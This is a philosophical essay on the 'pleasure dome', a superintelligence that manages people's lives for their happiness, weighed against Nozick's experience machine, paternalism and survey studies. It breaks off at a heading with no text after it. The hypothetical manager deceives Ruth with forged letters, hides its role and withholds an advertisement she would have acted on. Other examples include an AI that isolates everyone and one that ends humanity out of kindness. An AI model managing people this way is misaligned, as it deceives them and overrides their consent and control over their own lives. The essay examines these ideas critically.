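# Could a perfectly informed superintelligence be justified in managing human lives for their happiness?

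## The pleasure dome and the argument for managing people's happiness

The pleasure dome is a hypothetical case in moral and political philosophy. A superintelligence, meaning a mind far more capable than any human one, knows everything relevant about each person and arranges people's lives to make them as happy as possible. It is entirely benevolent and has the power to carry out its plans. The case raises an old question about whether knowing what would make another person happiest would entitle someone to run her life. Two branches of philosophy are relevant to this question. The theory of well-being concerns what makes a life good for the person who lives it, and the debate on paternalism concerns when anyone may interfere with people for their own good.

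Suppose that Ruth, a 46-year-old piano teacher, has such a superintelligence as her manager. It wakes her at ten to seven because it has tracked her sleep and knows that ten more minutes would leave her groggy until noon. It has changed her bread recipe because her blood shows the first traces of a deficiency, which she will now never notice. It holds her tram for ninety seconds so that she sits next to a fellow beekeeper, who will be a close friend by autumn. In the afternoon it lets one of her pupils play badly, because Ruth gets more joy from a pupil who struggles first. It also keeps her from seeing an advertisement for a post at a conservatory in another city. She would have applied and got the job, but the manager has worked through both futures to the end and knows that she would have been lonely by the second winter if she had taken it. She goes to bed content, as she does almost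 every night, and would say, if asked, that she has had a lucky life.

### Three versions of the dome

Everything in Ruth's day is real, including the tram, the pupil and the man with the bees. This is the managed-life version of the pleasure dome, in which people live among real people and things but the manager arranges their circumstances and outcomes. *Why a commitment to pluralism should limit how humanity is reengineered* presents a similar thought experiment, the "Experience Machine n.0", about how people who build a social world shape the lives that are possible for others in it, including future generations.

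A manager that cared only about the amount of happiness could produce it with much less work. In the stimulation version, it produces pleasure directly in Ruth's brain, and she needs no tram or pupils. Edmonds (2025), in *Thought experiment 8*, recalls a comic form of the idea, the "Orgasmatron" in Woody Allen's film *Sleeper* (1973). Some people already have electrodes in their brains for treatment or research, as the blog Slate Star Codex points out in a discussion of "wireheading", the usual name for this kind of direct stimulation. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline*, list chemicals, electricity, electromagnetic fields and games among the routes to the brain's pleasure centre, and expect that genetic changes, nanorobots and AI systems may join them. They think wireheading could either make human life more interesting or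 lead people to stop taking part in anything outside it. David Pearce advocates something similar in HedWeb's *The Hedonistic Imperative*, where he looks forward to descendants who all share "a sublime and all-pervasive happiness". He expects biological redesign to bring this about, with gradients of happiness and a great diversity of mental states, which is a richer picture than a person pressing a button for pleasure.

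In the simulation version, Ruth's whole happy day, including the beekeeper, is an illusion. Her life is like one in the experience machine, a device that the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined in 1974 and that gives its user any experiences she wants while she floats in a tank. How much of an illusion it is depends on the design. The Oxford blog Practical Ethics contrasts a machine that plays back other people's experiences with a more sophisticated one that puts everyone connected to it into a single virtual world, where they make choices, have relationships and achieve things. If the beekeeper were another connected person, Ruth would have a real friend, although the bench would still be simulated. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* gives an example involving a whole society, in which a benevolent superintelligence runs the world and has uploaded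 everyone.

Each version can still vary in several ways. Ruth may have agreed to the arrangement, once or every year, or nobody may have asked her. She may be able to leave. She may know that she has a manager, and she may have other people around her or none. These settings are hard to judge one at a time because they interact. Being able to leave is worth little to Ruth if she doesn't know she is being managed, and if the manager has already shaped her wishes, her consent is doubtful evidence that the arrangement suits her. Ruth might also enjoy her new friendship less if she knew that the manager had held the tram, so a manager that aims only at happiness has a standing reason to keep its role secret. The argument for management has to work in the most troubling case, where Ruth never agreed and doesn't know, because there would be much less to defend if she had knowingly agreed and could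 leave at any time.

### Where the idea comes from

The pleasure dome takes its name from Coleridge's *Kubla Khan* (1816), in which the Khan decrees a "stately pleasure-dome" on ten miles of fertile ground enclosed by walls and towers. The philosophical case shares little with the poem beyond a ruler's decree and a wall, since the poem has no managed inhabitants. The case has no canonical text, and no philosopher appears to have introduced it under this name. Both Ruth's story and the four-premise argument below are reconstructed from related works.

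Novelists had worked out the arrangement long before anyone proposed a machine for the job. Dostoyevsky, in *The Grand Inquisitor*, a chapter of *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), brings Christ back to sixteenth-century Seville, where the cardinal in charge of the Inquisition arrests him and explains why the Church no longer wants him. Christ gave people freedom of conscience, and in the cardinal's view it made them miserable. So the Church will take it off their hands. It will feed them, settle what they believe, decide who may live with whom and who may have children, and forgive their sins in advance, and they will have "the quiet humble happiness of weak creatures". They will be happy partly because their rulers lie to them: the cardinal thinks that nothing waits beyond the grave and means to promise them heaven anyway. He also reproaches Christ with having respected human beings too much.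 To respect them less and ask less of them, he says, would have been more like love. It would be hard to find a more direct statement of the thought that concern for people's happiness can compete with respect for them, and ought to win. (The cardinal burned almost a hundred heretics the day before, so he makes a poor model of benevolence.)

Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) sets the dispute in a scientific state, where the Controller, Mustapha Mond, debates a young man known as the Savage, who grew up outside it. Conditioning makes the citizens want to do what they ought to do, a drug called soma relieves any remaining unpleasantness, and a compulsory monthly treatment produces the bodily effects of fear and rage without anything to fear or be angry about. The Savage says that he likes the inconveniences, and that he wants God, poetry, danger and freedom. Mond replies that he is "claiming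 the right to be unhappy" and lists what that right includes, such as old age, cancer, hunger and typhoid, and the Savage says he claims them all.

Mond's reply is more clever than fair. The Savage has been making two complaints. The first is that a life without danger or nobility is a worse life, however pleasant. In the same vein, he said earlier that a man can be degraded by vices he enjoys. "Degrade him from what position?" Mond asked, arguing that the man is perfect as a happy, hard-working citizen and that one has to stick to one set of postulates. The Savage's second complaint is that a person may refuse happiness if he wants to. Mond treats both complaints as the second, which makes it look as if the Savage agrees that the dome would be best for him and only insists on a right to do without it.

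If the manager were an AI, the arrangement could start from a short instruction to make people happy. In the thought experiment behind his novel, which Béchard describes in *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence to...*, an AI gives absolute priority to protecting people and meeting their needs. Because human beings are the greatest threat to one another, it shuts each of them alone in a room forever, then builds each a separate reality out of that person's desires. Béchard finds this likelier than the better-known story of an AI that turns the universe into paperclips because someone told it to make paperclips. His AI follows human values, but with extreme rigidity. When he described the scenario to a friend, the friend answered, "Where do I sign up?" Kim, in *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, compares our wishes for AI with the wish of King Midas.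 An AI asked to get rid of tedious office meetings might get rid of the company, and one asked to stop someone missing a flight might hack the airport and shut it down.

Stories like these tend to confuse two faults. On the blog Overcoming Bias, readers of a post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, argued over a superintelligence trained on human smiles and over a future in which everyone's brain is wired for maximum happiness forever. Smiles are a bad measure of happiness, since a machine could put them on the faces of miserable people. Better knowledge of human beings would cure that fault, provided that the machine cared what people had meant (one reader insisted that the caring is the real issue). The wired brains, however, feel real pleasure, so if the instruction was to maximize pleasure, the machine has not misread it. Another reader asked why we shouldn't just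 say yes to such a future. Anyone who recoils from it and can't point to a misreading is objecting to the instruction itself, and so to the idea that happiness is all there is to want for people.

### What makes a life good, and who decides

Whether Ruth lost anything with the conservatory post depends on what well-being consists in. Philosophers distinguish things that are good for a person in themselves from things that are good only as a means, such as money. A theory of well-being lists the things that are good in themselves, and the list can be very short. *In Defense of Happiness* describes the three families of theories that philosophers generally recognise, which are based on mental states, desires or preferences, and objective goods.

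The mental-state theory that matters most here is hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a life better, and only pain makes it worse, for the person living it. Nozick used his machine to argue against hedonism, as Bramble (2016) explains in *The Experience Machine*, and few contemporary philosophers defend the view, according to *In Defense of Happiness*. The pleasures that count include those of food and sex, but also what Ruth feels when a pupil finally gets a fugue right.

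Suppose Ruth has a brother abroad whom she hasn't seen for years. He is in prison, and the manager sends her cheerful letters in his name. The theories judge these letters differently. A hedonist has to hold that they do her as much good as genuine ones would, so long as they give her the same pleasure and she never finds out. On a desire theory, well-being consists in getting what one wants. Ruth wants her brother to be well, and he isn't, so the letters leave that desire unsatisfied whatever she feels when she reads them. On an objective list theory, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants them, typically friendship, knowledge and achievement alongside happiness. By that standard the letters fail Ruth in two ways, because she has a false belief about her brother and isn't really corresponding with him.

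These rivals of hedonism have problems too. If someone's strongest desire is to count blades of grass, and counting them gives him no pleasure, it is odd to think that doing so benefits him. If friendship is on the list of goods, a convinced hermit benefits from company he can't stand. The choice of theory determines what the manager of the dome has to do. A hedonist manager would forge the letters. A manager that followed Ruth's desires would have to get her brother out of prison or change what she wants. One that worked from a list might send her to the conservatory after all, for the sake of the achievement, even though she would be lonely there.

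The missing advertisement also raises an issue that no theory of well-being settles. Even if Ruth is better off without the job, the manager interfered with her choices for her own good and without her consent, which is paternalism. A doctor who hides a grave diagnosis so that his patient can enjoy her summer is also being paternalistic. Critics of paternalism usually want to protect autonomy, which means governing one's own life by one's own judgement and values. A patient exercises autonomy when she declines an operation that she understands would probably give her five more years, because she would rather spend this year at home. She may be wrong about her own good, but autonomy includes the freedom to be wrong. Ruth's case is awkward because she makes dozens of choices a day by her own values and nobody ever stops her, but the manager influences what information reaches her.

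### The argument

The case for the manager comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. The welfare premise: a person's life goes well exactly to the extent that it is happy.
2. The knowledge premise: the manager knows better than the person what will make her happiest.
3. The capacity premise: the manager can and will bring about what it knows to be best.
4. The permission premise: whoever knows what is best for a person and can bring it about may do so without her agreement.

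Conclusion: the manager may arrange a person's life for the greatest happiness without her agreement.

The conclusion does follow, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise, but two steps depend on the stipulation that the manager has complete information. By the welfare premise, the happiest life open to Ruth is the best one for her, and by the knowledge premise, the manager knows which life that is. It could know this without knowing that the life is best for her, just as someone can know which road is shortest without knowing that it is also the cheapest. But if the welfare premise is true, a manager with complete information knows that too. Complete information is also needed because the permission premise covers only someone who knows what is best, and one can know better than Ruth while still knowing rather little. With the capacity premise added, the manager meets both conditions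 for permission.

The argument considers one person at a time, but one person's happiness can conflict with another's. If Ruth and the beekeeper would each be happiest in the last free cottage by the lake, no manager can give both of them their happiest life. Stimulation and simulation avoid this conflict because one person's illusion doesn't take up lakeshore that someone else wants. In the managed-life version, the manager needs a rule for distributing happiness, and if it gives the cottage to the beekeeper, it interferes with Ruth's life for his good. The permission premise only allows interfering with a person for her own sake, so a defender of the real-world dome would need a further premise about trading one person's happiness against another's.

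Most objections are to the welfare premise and the permission premise. Nozick's experience machine is an objection to the welfare premise, as is the complaint that a managed life lacks real achievement or meaning. Some doubt the knowledge premise because complete information about a person's body and history might not include what is good for her. Critics of paternalism object to the permission premise, as do critics of domination, which is being subject to another's power to interfere at will, whether or not the power is used. The Slow Panic's *The Solved World*, a blog essay about a benevolent superintelligence that comprehensively manages human life, compares living under such management to being a slave whose master is generous and never punishes. The manager's power to shape what people want raises problems for more than one premise, because the manager can produce both the desires it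 satisfies and the consent people freely give.

It matters which premise a critic rejects. A critic who rejects only the welfare premise can keep the other three and restate the argument with a better theory of well-being, in which friendship and knowledge replace pleasure. The new argument may then fail at the capacity premise, since some goods are perhaps impossible to deliver. If Ruth's achievement has to be her own work, the manager can't do it for her. A critic who rejects the permission premise can grant that Ruth would be better off in every respect and still hold that the manager has to ask her. The philosopher John Tasioulas combines the two objections. He opposes an ethics for AI that maximises the satisfaction of preferences. He defends a plurality of values, which counts against the welfare premise, and the importance of procedures as well as outcomes, which counts against the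 permission premise. He also gives participation a central place in both well-being and morality, which counts against both premises.

By stipulation, the capacity premise is true and the manager means well. Without these stipulations, a reader could reject the dome just because an actual ruler who claimed to know what makes people happy would probably be mistaken or lying. The reader would not have to decide whether happiness is what matters or whether anyone may impose it. A reader could similarly object to Kim's closed airport because of error, and to the cardinal's bonfires because of cruelty. Neither objection applies to a manager that makes no mistakes and wishes Ruth well.

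Goodwill doesn't determine what the manager will do, though. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, Metzinger imagines a superintelligence as knowledgeable and kind as Ruth's manager. It knows that no one can suffer from not existing, and concludes that non-existence is in the best interest of all future self-conscious beings on the planet. It reasons that human beings can't see this because evolution has left them with a strong bias in favour of existing. Then it decides to act benevolently. It differs from Ruth's manager in its theory of what is good for people, giving decisive weight to the absence of suffering, while Ruth's manager works for the greatest happiness.

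## Nozick's experience machine and what it shows about a managed life

Ruth's manager works for the greatest happiness because of the welfare premise. The best-known attack on that premise is the experience machine, a thought experiment that takes up four paragraphs of Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Experience Machine*, Dan Weijers listed twenty-eight scholars in 2014 who had written that the thought experiment refutes hedonism and similar theories, and his list was not exhaustive.

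### Smart's electrode operator

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), published a year before Nozick's book, the philosopher J. J. C. Smart describes something very close to the stimulation version of the dome. He starts from experiments in which the psychologists Olds and Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats. The rats learned to press a lever to send current to certain regions, and some pressed it every few seconds for hours. Smart then imagines a bald man of the future with several electrodes in his skull, one each for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. The man works a few hours a week and spends much of his time at the switch.

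Smart then removes the practical objections one at a time. Overeating makes people ill and spoils later pleasures, but electrodes might not, because they bypass the body's chemistry. People might lose interest in everything else until the human race died out, so he supposes that the operator does his full share of work at the office and uses the electrodes for a few hours at home. He concludes that a pure hedonist would have to call a society of such people satisfactory. Smart was a utilitarian himself, but he still can't help wanting to say that men were made for higher things, even though he knows that evolution didn't make them for any purpose.

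Smart offers an explanation for the reluctance. If someone told us that from tomorrow we would be forced to be electrode operators, we would be annoyed today, even if we knew that we would then be perfectly contented. He once had the reverse experience with a cable car. He bought a ticket knowing that he would soon regret it, and he would have been annoyed if they had refused to sell it to him. Smart thinks that when we call someone happy, we say that he is contented and enjoying himself, but we also express approval of being in that state. Two people can therefore agree about everything the operator feels and still disagree about whether he is happy.

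This makes it hard to give the manager a simple instruction. If calling a life happy partly means approving of it, complete information about Ruth's brain won't settle which of her possible lives is the happiest, because the answer also depends on whose approval counts. The welfare premise is clearer if happiness just means how good Ruth's life feels to her, which is also how a hedonist would understand it.

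Someone might dislike the operator's life just because it is monotonous, repeating the same three or four pleasures. That objection doesn't apply to Nozick's machine, which offers every experience there is.

### The machine of 1974

In Nozick's original version, "superduper neuropsychologists" use electrodes to stimulate the user's brain as she floats in a tank, so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. She programs the machine herself, choosing two years of experiences at a time from a large library that businesses have compiled by researching the lives of many other people. After each two years, she comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two. Nozick asks whether she should do this for life.

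While the user is in the tank, she doesn't know that she is there, so the thought that none of it is real can't spoil her experience. Everyone else can plug in too, so nobody needs to stay outside to look after them, and Nozick asks readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines. He dismisses the few moments of distress before plugging in as trivial next to a lifetime of bliss. This leaves the user to weigh only how her life would feel from the inside and whatever else she cares about.

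Nozick thinks we would refuse, and he gives three reasons. First, we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. Sometimes we want the experience only because we want to do the thing itself. Ruth, for example, would not care for the feeling of having taught someone a fugue if she had no wish to teach. Second, we want to be a certain sort of person, and he says someone who has spent years in the tank is "an indeterminate blob". There is no fact about whether she is kind or brave, which is why he calls plugging in a kind of suicide. Third, the machine confines its user to a reality that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper. He suggests that this is why people argue so bitterly about psychoactive drugs, which some regard as small experience machines and others as a route to that deeper reality.

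The strength of these reasons depends on how much the user's mind does in the tank. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, distinguishes two readings. In one, the user who is "reading an interesting book" has only a dreamlike picture of herself turning pages and finding them interesting. In the other, she takes in every word, is surprised by the ideas and wonders whether to accept them, although nothing she does has any effect outside. A user of the second machine could learn all of physics and history, so she would hardly be out of touch with reality. Kraut doubts that Nozick meant the second reading, but it matters for the simulation version of the dome because a manager with complete information could easily provide such a machine. Ruth, for example, could study Bach's actual music in a simulated room. Kraut thinks that hearing Bach's violin sonatas in the machine would be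 as good for a music lover as an indistinguishable real recital. He is not a hedonist, but he believes that many different things are good for us and that all of them are experiences of some kind.

Nozick's "blob" remark also looks too harsh for the richer machine. A woman who has spent two years thinking about Bach surely has tastes and opinions. She may have no moral character if character requires choices between real alternatives, as Kraut thinks Nozick assumed.

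### Changing the user and changing the world

Nozick expects people to answer his reasons for not plugging in by imagining a better machine, so he imagines one himself. The transformation machine turns us into whatever sort of person we would like to be, provided that we remain ourselves. Ruth could use it to become braver and more patient. If the only problem with the tank were that it left her without a character, she could now acquire one before plugging in. Nozick is sure that nobody would use the transformation machine and then plug in, and he infers that something matters besides our experiences and what we are like. He doesn't think the trouble is a mismatch between the two, because he thinks people would still be reluctant if the experience machine offered only experiences that were possible for the person using it.

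Perhaps, then, we want to make a difference in the world. The result machine produces in the world any result the user would have produced and adds her contribution to whatever she does jointly with other people. If Ruth would have taught forty children to play, the machine gives forty children that ability. Together, the three machines supply the experiences, the character and the results, and it's hard to name anything a fourth could add.

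Nozick says that what disturbs him most about the machines is "their living of our lives for us". He suggests that perhaps we want to live, which he calls an active verb, in contact with reality, and that no machine can do this for us. He thinks this idea is connected to free will and to causal accounts of knowledge, but he doesn't work out the connections. He also says that he won't pursue the details of the machines, and he doesn't ask whether we would accept all three together.

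Nozick ends the passage by saying that we can't claim that only the feelings of animals limit what we may do to them until we know what matters for people besides their experiences, and know that it doesn't matter for animals too. So the machine first appeared in an argument about what a more powerful creature may do to a less powerful one if the less powerful one feels nothing bad, a question that Ruth's manager could also ask about her.

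### What changed in 1989

Nozick revised the thought experiment in *The Examined Life* (1989). The machine now comes from "friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy", who are a little like the benevolent manager of the dome. The user can program tomorrow, a week, a year or the rest of her life, add uncertainty with a random device, and won't remember plugging in. Nozick objects to spending one's life on the machine but not to trying it for a while, since it might teach people something or give them acceptable pleasures in limited doses.

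This concession in Nozick's later view leaves room for Smart's operator, who has a job and goes to the electrodes only in the evening. It doesn't support the stimulation version of the dome, because a manager that wanted the greatest happiness and could produce it by flipping a switch would have no reason to stop after a few hours.

The more important change is in what the machine is meant to test. In 1974 Nozick wrote about what matters to us and what we want. In 1989 he wrote that the question is one of value, whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best. In his view, a connection to reality is important whether or not we desire it, and we desire it because it is important. He therefore warns against reading him as saying that the machine is bad because it leaves that desire unsatisfied. The connection he has in mind is active and includes exploring reality, responding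 to it, altering it and creating something new.

He also gives a case without the machine. Suppose your child will have a life full of satisfactions that all depend on deception. The critics who praise her paintings laugh at them in private, her husband has secret affairs, and her children detest her, but she never finds out. He thinks few parents would wish for this, however pleasant it felt. The daughter wants her husband to be faithful, not just to enjoy believing that he is, and she enjoys the belief because she thinks it's true. The cheerful letters that Ruth gets in her brother's name deceive her in the same way, and the manager can send them without putting her in a tank.

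Nozick also considers giving everyone a coordinated part of the same illusion. He grants that this may be less objectionable, but he still objects because he wants a world that is both shared and real.

One of Nozick's 1989 arguments involves neither machines nor deception. He imagines a graph of someone's happiness over her lifetime. If only the total mattered, we wouldn't care whether the line went up or down so long as the area under it stayed the same. Nozick says most of us would prefer a life that gets happier, and would give up some happiness to have it. If he is right, a manager that maximised Ruth's total happiness would sometimes give her the wrong life, one with a wonderful youth and a slow decline, because its total was slightly higher. This objection applies to all three versions of the dome, but it is fairly easy to meet, since a defender of management could tell the manager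 to count the shape of a life as well as the amount of happiness in it. The other objections are harder to accommodate because they concern things other than feelings.

### From refusing to plug in to what is good for us

The argument that many readers take from the machine can be written out like this:

1. If hedonism is true, life in the machine is at least as good for a person as any other life she could have.
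2. Most people would refuse to plug in for life.
3. Their refusal shows that some other life would be better for them.

Conclusion: hedonism is false.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Hawkins (2016) points out in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* that a real life could in principle contain as much pleasure as the machine's best program, but that this is extremely unlikely, and even then the two would only tie. The premise also holds for theories that value other experiences besides pleasure. Since the machine can produce any experience, anything it fails to provide can't be an experience. The argument therefore applies to a much wider range of theories than hedonism, and a manager couldn't escape it by giving Ruth deep and varied experiences instead of merely pleasant ones.

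The second premise is a prediction about behaviour, so it has to be tested with surveys. The argument depends on the third premise, which moves from what we would choose to what is good for us, but people want many things that may not be good for them. Hawkins says that she would refuse the machine because she would never learn what became of the people she loves, and she is fairly sure that she would want to know this even if knowing were not good for her. If many people refuse for reasons like hers, their refusal does not show that hedonism is false. People might also refuse out of fear or caution, a possibility hedonists have emphasized.

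The claim that whatever we want most is best for us would close the gap only by assuming a desire theory of well-being, which a hedonist has no reason to grant. Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that the thought experiment itself presupposes a desire theory, so only desire theorists should accept its terms, and it can't be used to support their theory.

Bramble has a better way to read it. In his view the choice only helps readers to picture the case, and they can skip it and ask directly whether life in a machine that never breaks down would be best for someone, whether a stranger or their own sister. Hedonism implies that it would, so if the answer is no, hedonism is false. This reading needs no claim about what people would choose, and it fits Nozick's denial in 1989 that getting what we desire is the standard. But it leaves Nozick with no argument that life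 in the machine would not be best. He relies on readers to find this obvious, so the case against hedonism depends on whether they are right to.

Not everyone finds this argument in the original text. Feldman (2011), in *What We Learn from the Experience Machine*, suggests that the passage may work like a Rorschach test, with each reader seeing a different argument in it. Bramble reports Feldman's point that the 1974 passage never mentions well-being and is almost entirely about psychology. That seems fair of the 1974 passage, but the later book does discuss the best life. The argument about well-being is also worth discussing whoever thought of it.

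If the argument succeeds, it refutes hedonism by showing that something good is missing from the tank, even if it doesn't identify what that good is. But we have to know what it is to say whether Ruth is missing it too.

### A machine without a plug

Ruth also differs from Nozick's user in that she never chose her situation. In *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, Frischmann and Selinger argue that the plug in Nozick's story keeps readers focused on one person's decision about her own life, so they don't worry about paternalism or social engineering. Their "Experience Machine n.0" has no plug. Over a few decades, companies connect sensors and automated systems around, on and inside human beings until a single smart environment covers the Earth and gives everyone the greatest possible happiness at the lowest social cost. The reader has to decide whether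 anyone should build it, since nobody is offered a choice about entering it.

Finding one's way around, learning, making decisions and getting on with others all take effort, so a superintelligence managing people for their happiness would take over as much of this as it could. It would also shape their tastes and expectations. People adapt to their circumstances, and the easiest way to satisfy billions of them is to get them to expect very little. But refined tastes might bring enough pleasure to justify the effort of developing and satisfying them, in which case the system would fill the world with happy, cultivated people. Either way, the system would decide what people enjoy instead of letting them find out by trying things.

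The "lowest social cost" in this set-up explains some of what is disturbing about it. Ruth's manager has no budget to protect, so it has no reason to make her easy to please just to save money. But it might still change her tastes if that made her happier, which would raise the same worry even though the motive was not to save money.

Frischmann and Selinger say that building their machine would amount to forcing everyone into Nozick's. They are right about consent, but the comparison is less convincing as a description of the lives inside, because the inhabitants of the new machine still have real neighbours and real weather, as Ruth does. They think that few people would agree to build it and that even a committed hedonist would hesitate before imposing it on others. When they put the case to the philosopher Peter Singer, he thought about it and disagreed. He said that he was enough of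 a hedonist to regard democracy as a means, and that optimum happiness for all sentient beings, forever, would be worth more. Singer's answer depends on more than hedonism, because one could agree with him about what makes lives good and still think that nobody may arrange other people's lives without asking them.

They admit that the machine would be much harder to turn down if the only alternative were the world exactly as it is, with all its misery, but they reply that we can build better worlds than either. They also admit that earlier generations shaped our present distaste for the machine, just as a gradual introduction could train later ones to like it. A popular vote is therefore weak evidence for or against the machine.

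### Where Ruth's life differs from the machine

Nozick's judgement about well-being, if sound, also applies to a dome that nobody chose. Bramble notes that if someone plugged you in while you were asleep, life in the machine would still not seem to be the best one for you. But Nozick's case can't be used to test the permission premise, because his user consents. Someone could think that the machine offers the best life there is and still object to being put in it while asleep.

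However, the versions of the dome differ in the contact with reality they allow. The table lists Nozick's three reasons from 1974 against plugging in, along with his concern about machines living our lives for us. It assumes that stimulation and simulation both last a lifetime.

| Nozick's reason for refusing | Stimulation version | Simulation version | Managed-life version |
|---|---|---|---|
| We want to do things | Applies | Applies, but less if real people share the illusion | Does not apply: Ruth teaches real pupils |
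| We want to be a certain sort of person | Applies | Depends on whether she can think and choose inside | Does not apply as it stands: Ruth has a character, though the manager may shape it |
| We want contact with a reality that people did not make | Applies | Applies | Mostly does not apply, but Ruth is wrong about why things happen to her |
| We want to live our lives ourselves | Applies | Applies | Open |

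The entries in the simulation column are less clear-cut than they look. In 1989 Nozick said that a person on the machine would make no choices, but that depends on the design. Bramble describes a machine that improves the options its user seems to have and leaves her to choose among them. Nozick's third reason was that the machine limits us to a world no deeper than people can construct, but a superintelligence could presumably construct a much deeper one. Ruth could spend her life exploring it and never reach the end. It would still be a world someone had made up for her, though, and the beekeeper in it might not be a real person.

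Nozick's objection to stimulation and simulation is strong if the judgement behind it is sound, which hedonists deny. It is much weaker against the managed life. Ruth's pupils, friend and bread are real, but she is wrong about how she came by some of them, because she puts down to luck what the manager arranged. Nozick would count that against her life, and the forged letters more heavily. But a manager could stop forging letters, and even tell her about the tram, without giving up the management, though she might be less happy.

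Frischmann and Selinger imagine a machine that offers no extra happiness, in which your life would feel exactly like the life you will have outside. A hedonist should be indifferent between the two. They suspect that most people wouldn't be, and they explain this by the value people place on free will. Nozick could explain it equally well by the value people place on contact with reality, because the two lives differ in that respect too.

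Two real lives can turn out the same even though only one is managed. In one, a manager holds Ruth's tram for ninety seconds and hides the advertisement for the conservatory post. In the other, the tram is late because a door has jammed, and the wind carries off the page with the advertisement. Either way, Ruth makes the same friend, teaches the same children and is just as content. Someone indifferent between these lives has no complaint about her well-being in the managed one. Preferring the unmanaged life requires a reason that doesn't apply to the jammed door, such as that her friendship is somebody else's work or that somebody has been choosing for her. The three reasons Nozick gave in 1974 don't supply one. His remark about machines that live our lives for us might, but he never says how much a machine has to do before it is living someone's life for her, and holding a tram seems rather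 little.

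## Whether the refusal to plug in is good evidence against hedonism

People may refuse to plug in because they distrust the machine, hate the idea of a tank, feel responsible for their families or just want to keep the life they have, and none of these reasons counts against hedonism. Psychologists have observed status quo bias, an inappropriate preference for things to stay as they are, in many kinds of decision. Since 2010, several philosophers have tried to separate these motives by changing Nozick's story and counting people's answers.

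### What people choose when the story changes

Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice in a 2010 study. In his story, as The Chronicle of Higher Education retells it, a man comes to your door and explains that your brain has been plugged into an experience machine by mistake and that your whole life so far has been a computer program. He asks whether you would like to be unplugged.

According to Weijers's workshop slides, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), De Brigard gave versions of this story to groups of 24 students. He told one group that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and another that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (2017), Rowland reports that 87% preferred the machine to prison and 50% preferred it to Monaco.

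The prison result isn't surprising, since someone can value reality and still not want to live in a cell. The Monaco result is harder to explain, because the life outside is real and probably very pleasant. Both Nozick and a hedonist would have reason to recommend it, yet half the students chose to stay plugged in, seemingly because they were attached to the life they knew.

Such attachment need not be irrational, because anyone who leaves the machine may lose everyone she has ever cared about. Basil Smith made this point in 2011 and also objected that De Brigard's samples were small and his procedure unclear. When De Brigard emphasised that life outside would be unlike the students' life so far, 59% chose to stay. Smith put more stress on having to start again from nothing, and 71% of his more varied sample chose to stay. Weijers (2014), *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the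 experience machine!*, reports both figures and notes that De Brigard never gave his students Nozick's original story. We therefore don't know how much the reversal itself changed their answers.

In August 2012, Weijers surveyed four first-year classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, giving each student one of seven stories. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original version, 66 preferred reality. Other versions changed the story in stages. Rewriting it to remove irrelevant worries raised the share who favoured the machine by 16 percentage points, and asking about a stranger called Boris instead of the reader raised it by another 12. In the last version, Boris has just found out that he has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences came from the machine. He has to choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing.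 Asked what would be best for Boris himself, 54.5% of 77 students said the machine.

Giving Boris a divided past added the final 12 points. An earlier trial in 2011 found the same gap, though it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. In that trial, 60% chose the machine for a Boris with a divided past and 48% for an ordinary Boris. If choosing for a stranger also weakens people's attachment to their own lives, status quo bias could account for more than half of the total shift. It doesn't account for all of the shift, although Weijers had called it the best explanation of why people refuse in an earlier paper, *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*.

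According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that ignored something the story had told them, such as a worry that it would break down. Weijers attributed another tenth of the refusals to overactive imagination because those students called the machine scary or unnatural. The encyclopedia's article rightly objects to this, because the artificiality of life in the machine is one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, tested the idea that philosophers' training protects them from such mistakes and found evidence against it: 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39% of the non-philosophers who chose it.

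In a 2018 study summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven replaced the tank and wires of Nozick's machine with a pill that offered pleasant experiences. They found that 53% of people accepted the pill, while 29% accepted a short version of the original machine. The pill changes how its user feels but not how she perceives the world, so she still has real neighbours and real work. People might therefore prefer it because they dislike electrodes, or because they want to stay in contact with reality, as Nozick thought. Testing a pill that produced a complete lifelong illusion would help distinguish between these explanations.

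In his 2018 slides, Weijers looked at relationships. He asked 140 Americans, recruited online, about a machine that would give them enhanced versions of their favourite people but no contact with anyone real, and 42% said that accepting would be best for them. He told another 101 people that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own, and 68% of them would accept. So many people who refuse seem to mind losing particular people more than losing reality in general. But this doesn't settle whether they mind because real relationships are good in themselves or because an empty house would make them miserable. (People who felt depressed or were keen on virtual reality were also more willing to plug in, though Weijers warned that he had tested many traits without correcting for the number.)

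In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion to the possible explanations of refusal and points to people who find meaning and fulfilment in virtual environments such as Second Life. Those people know they are in a virtual world, though, and can meet others there and log off. Their example makes a shared, voluntary simulation more attractive, but we can learn little from it about a solitary illusion that someone never discovers.

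In most of these surveys the machine also offers a far more enjoyable life. Rowland argues that someone can choose it for that reason and still think that reality is good for people. On this view, which he calls pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, pleasure is the weightiest good but not the only one, so a very pleasant illusion can be better for someone than a much less pleasant reality. The slight majority who favored the machine in Boris's case therefore need not be hedonists. Weijers himself concluded only that his version gives no strong evidence either way.

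### Hedonists on the desire for reality

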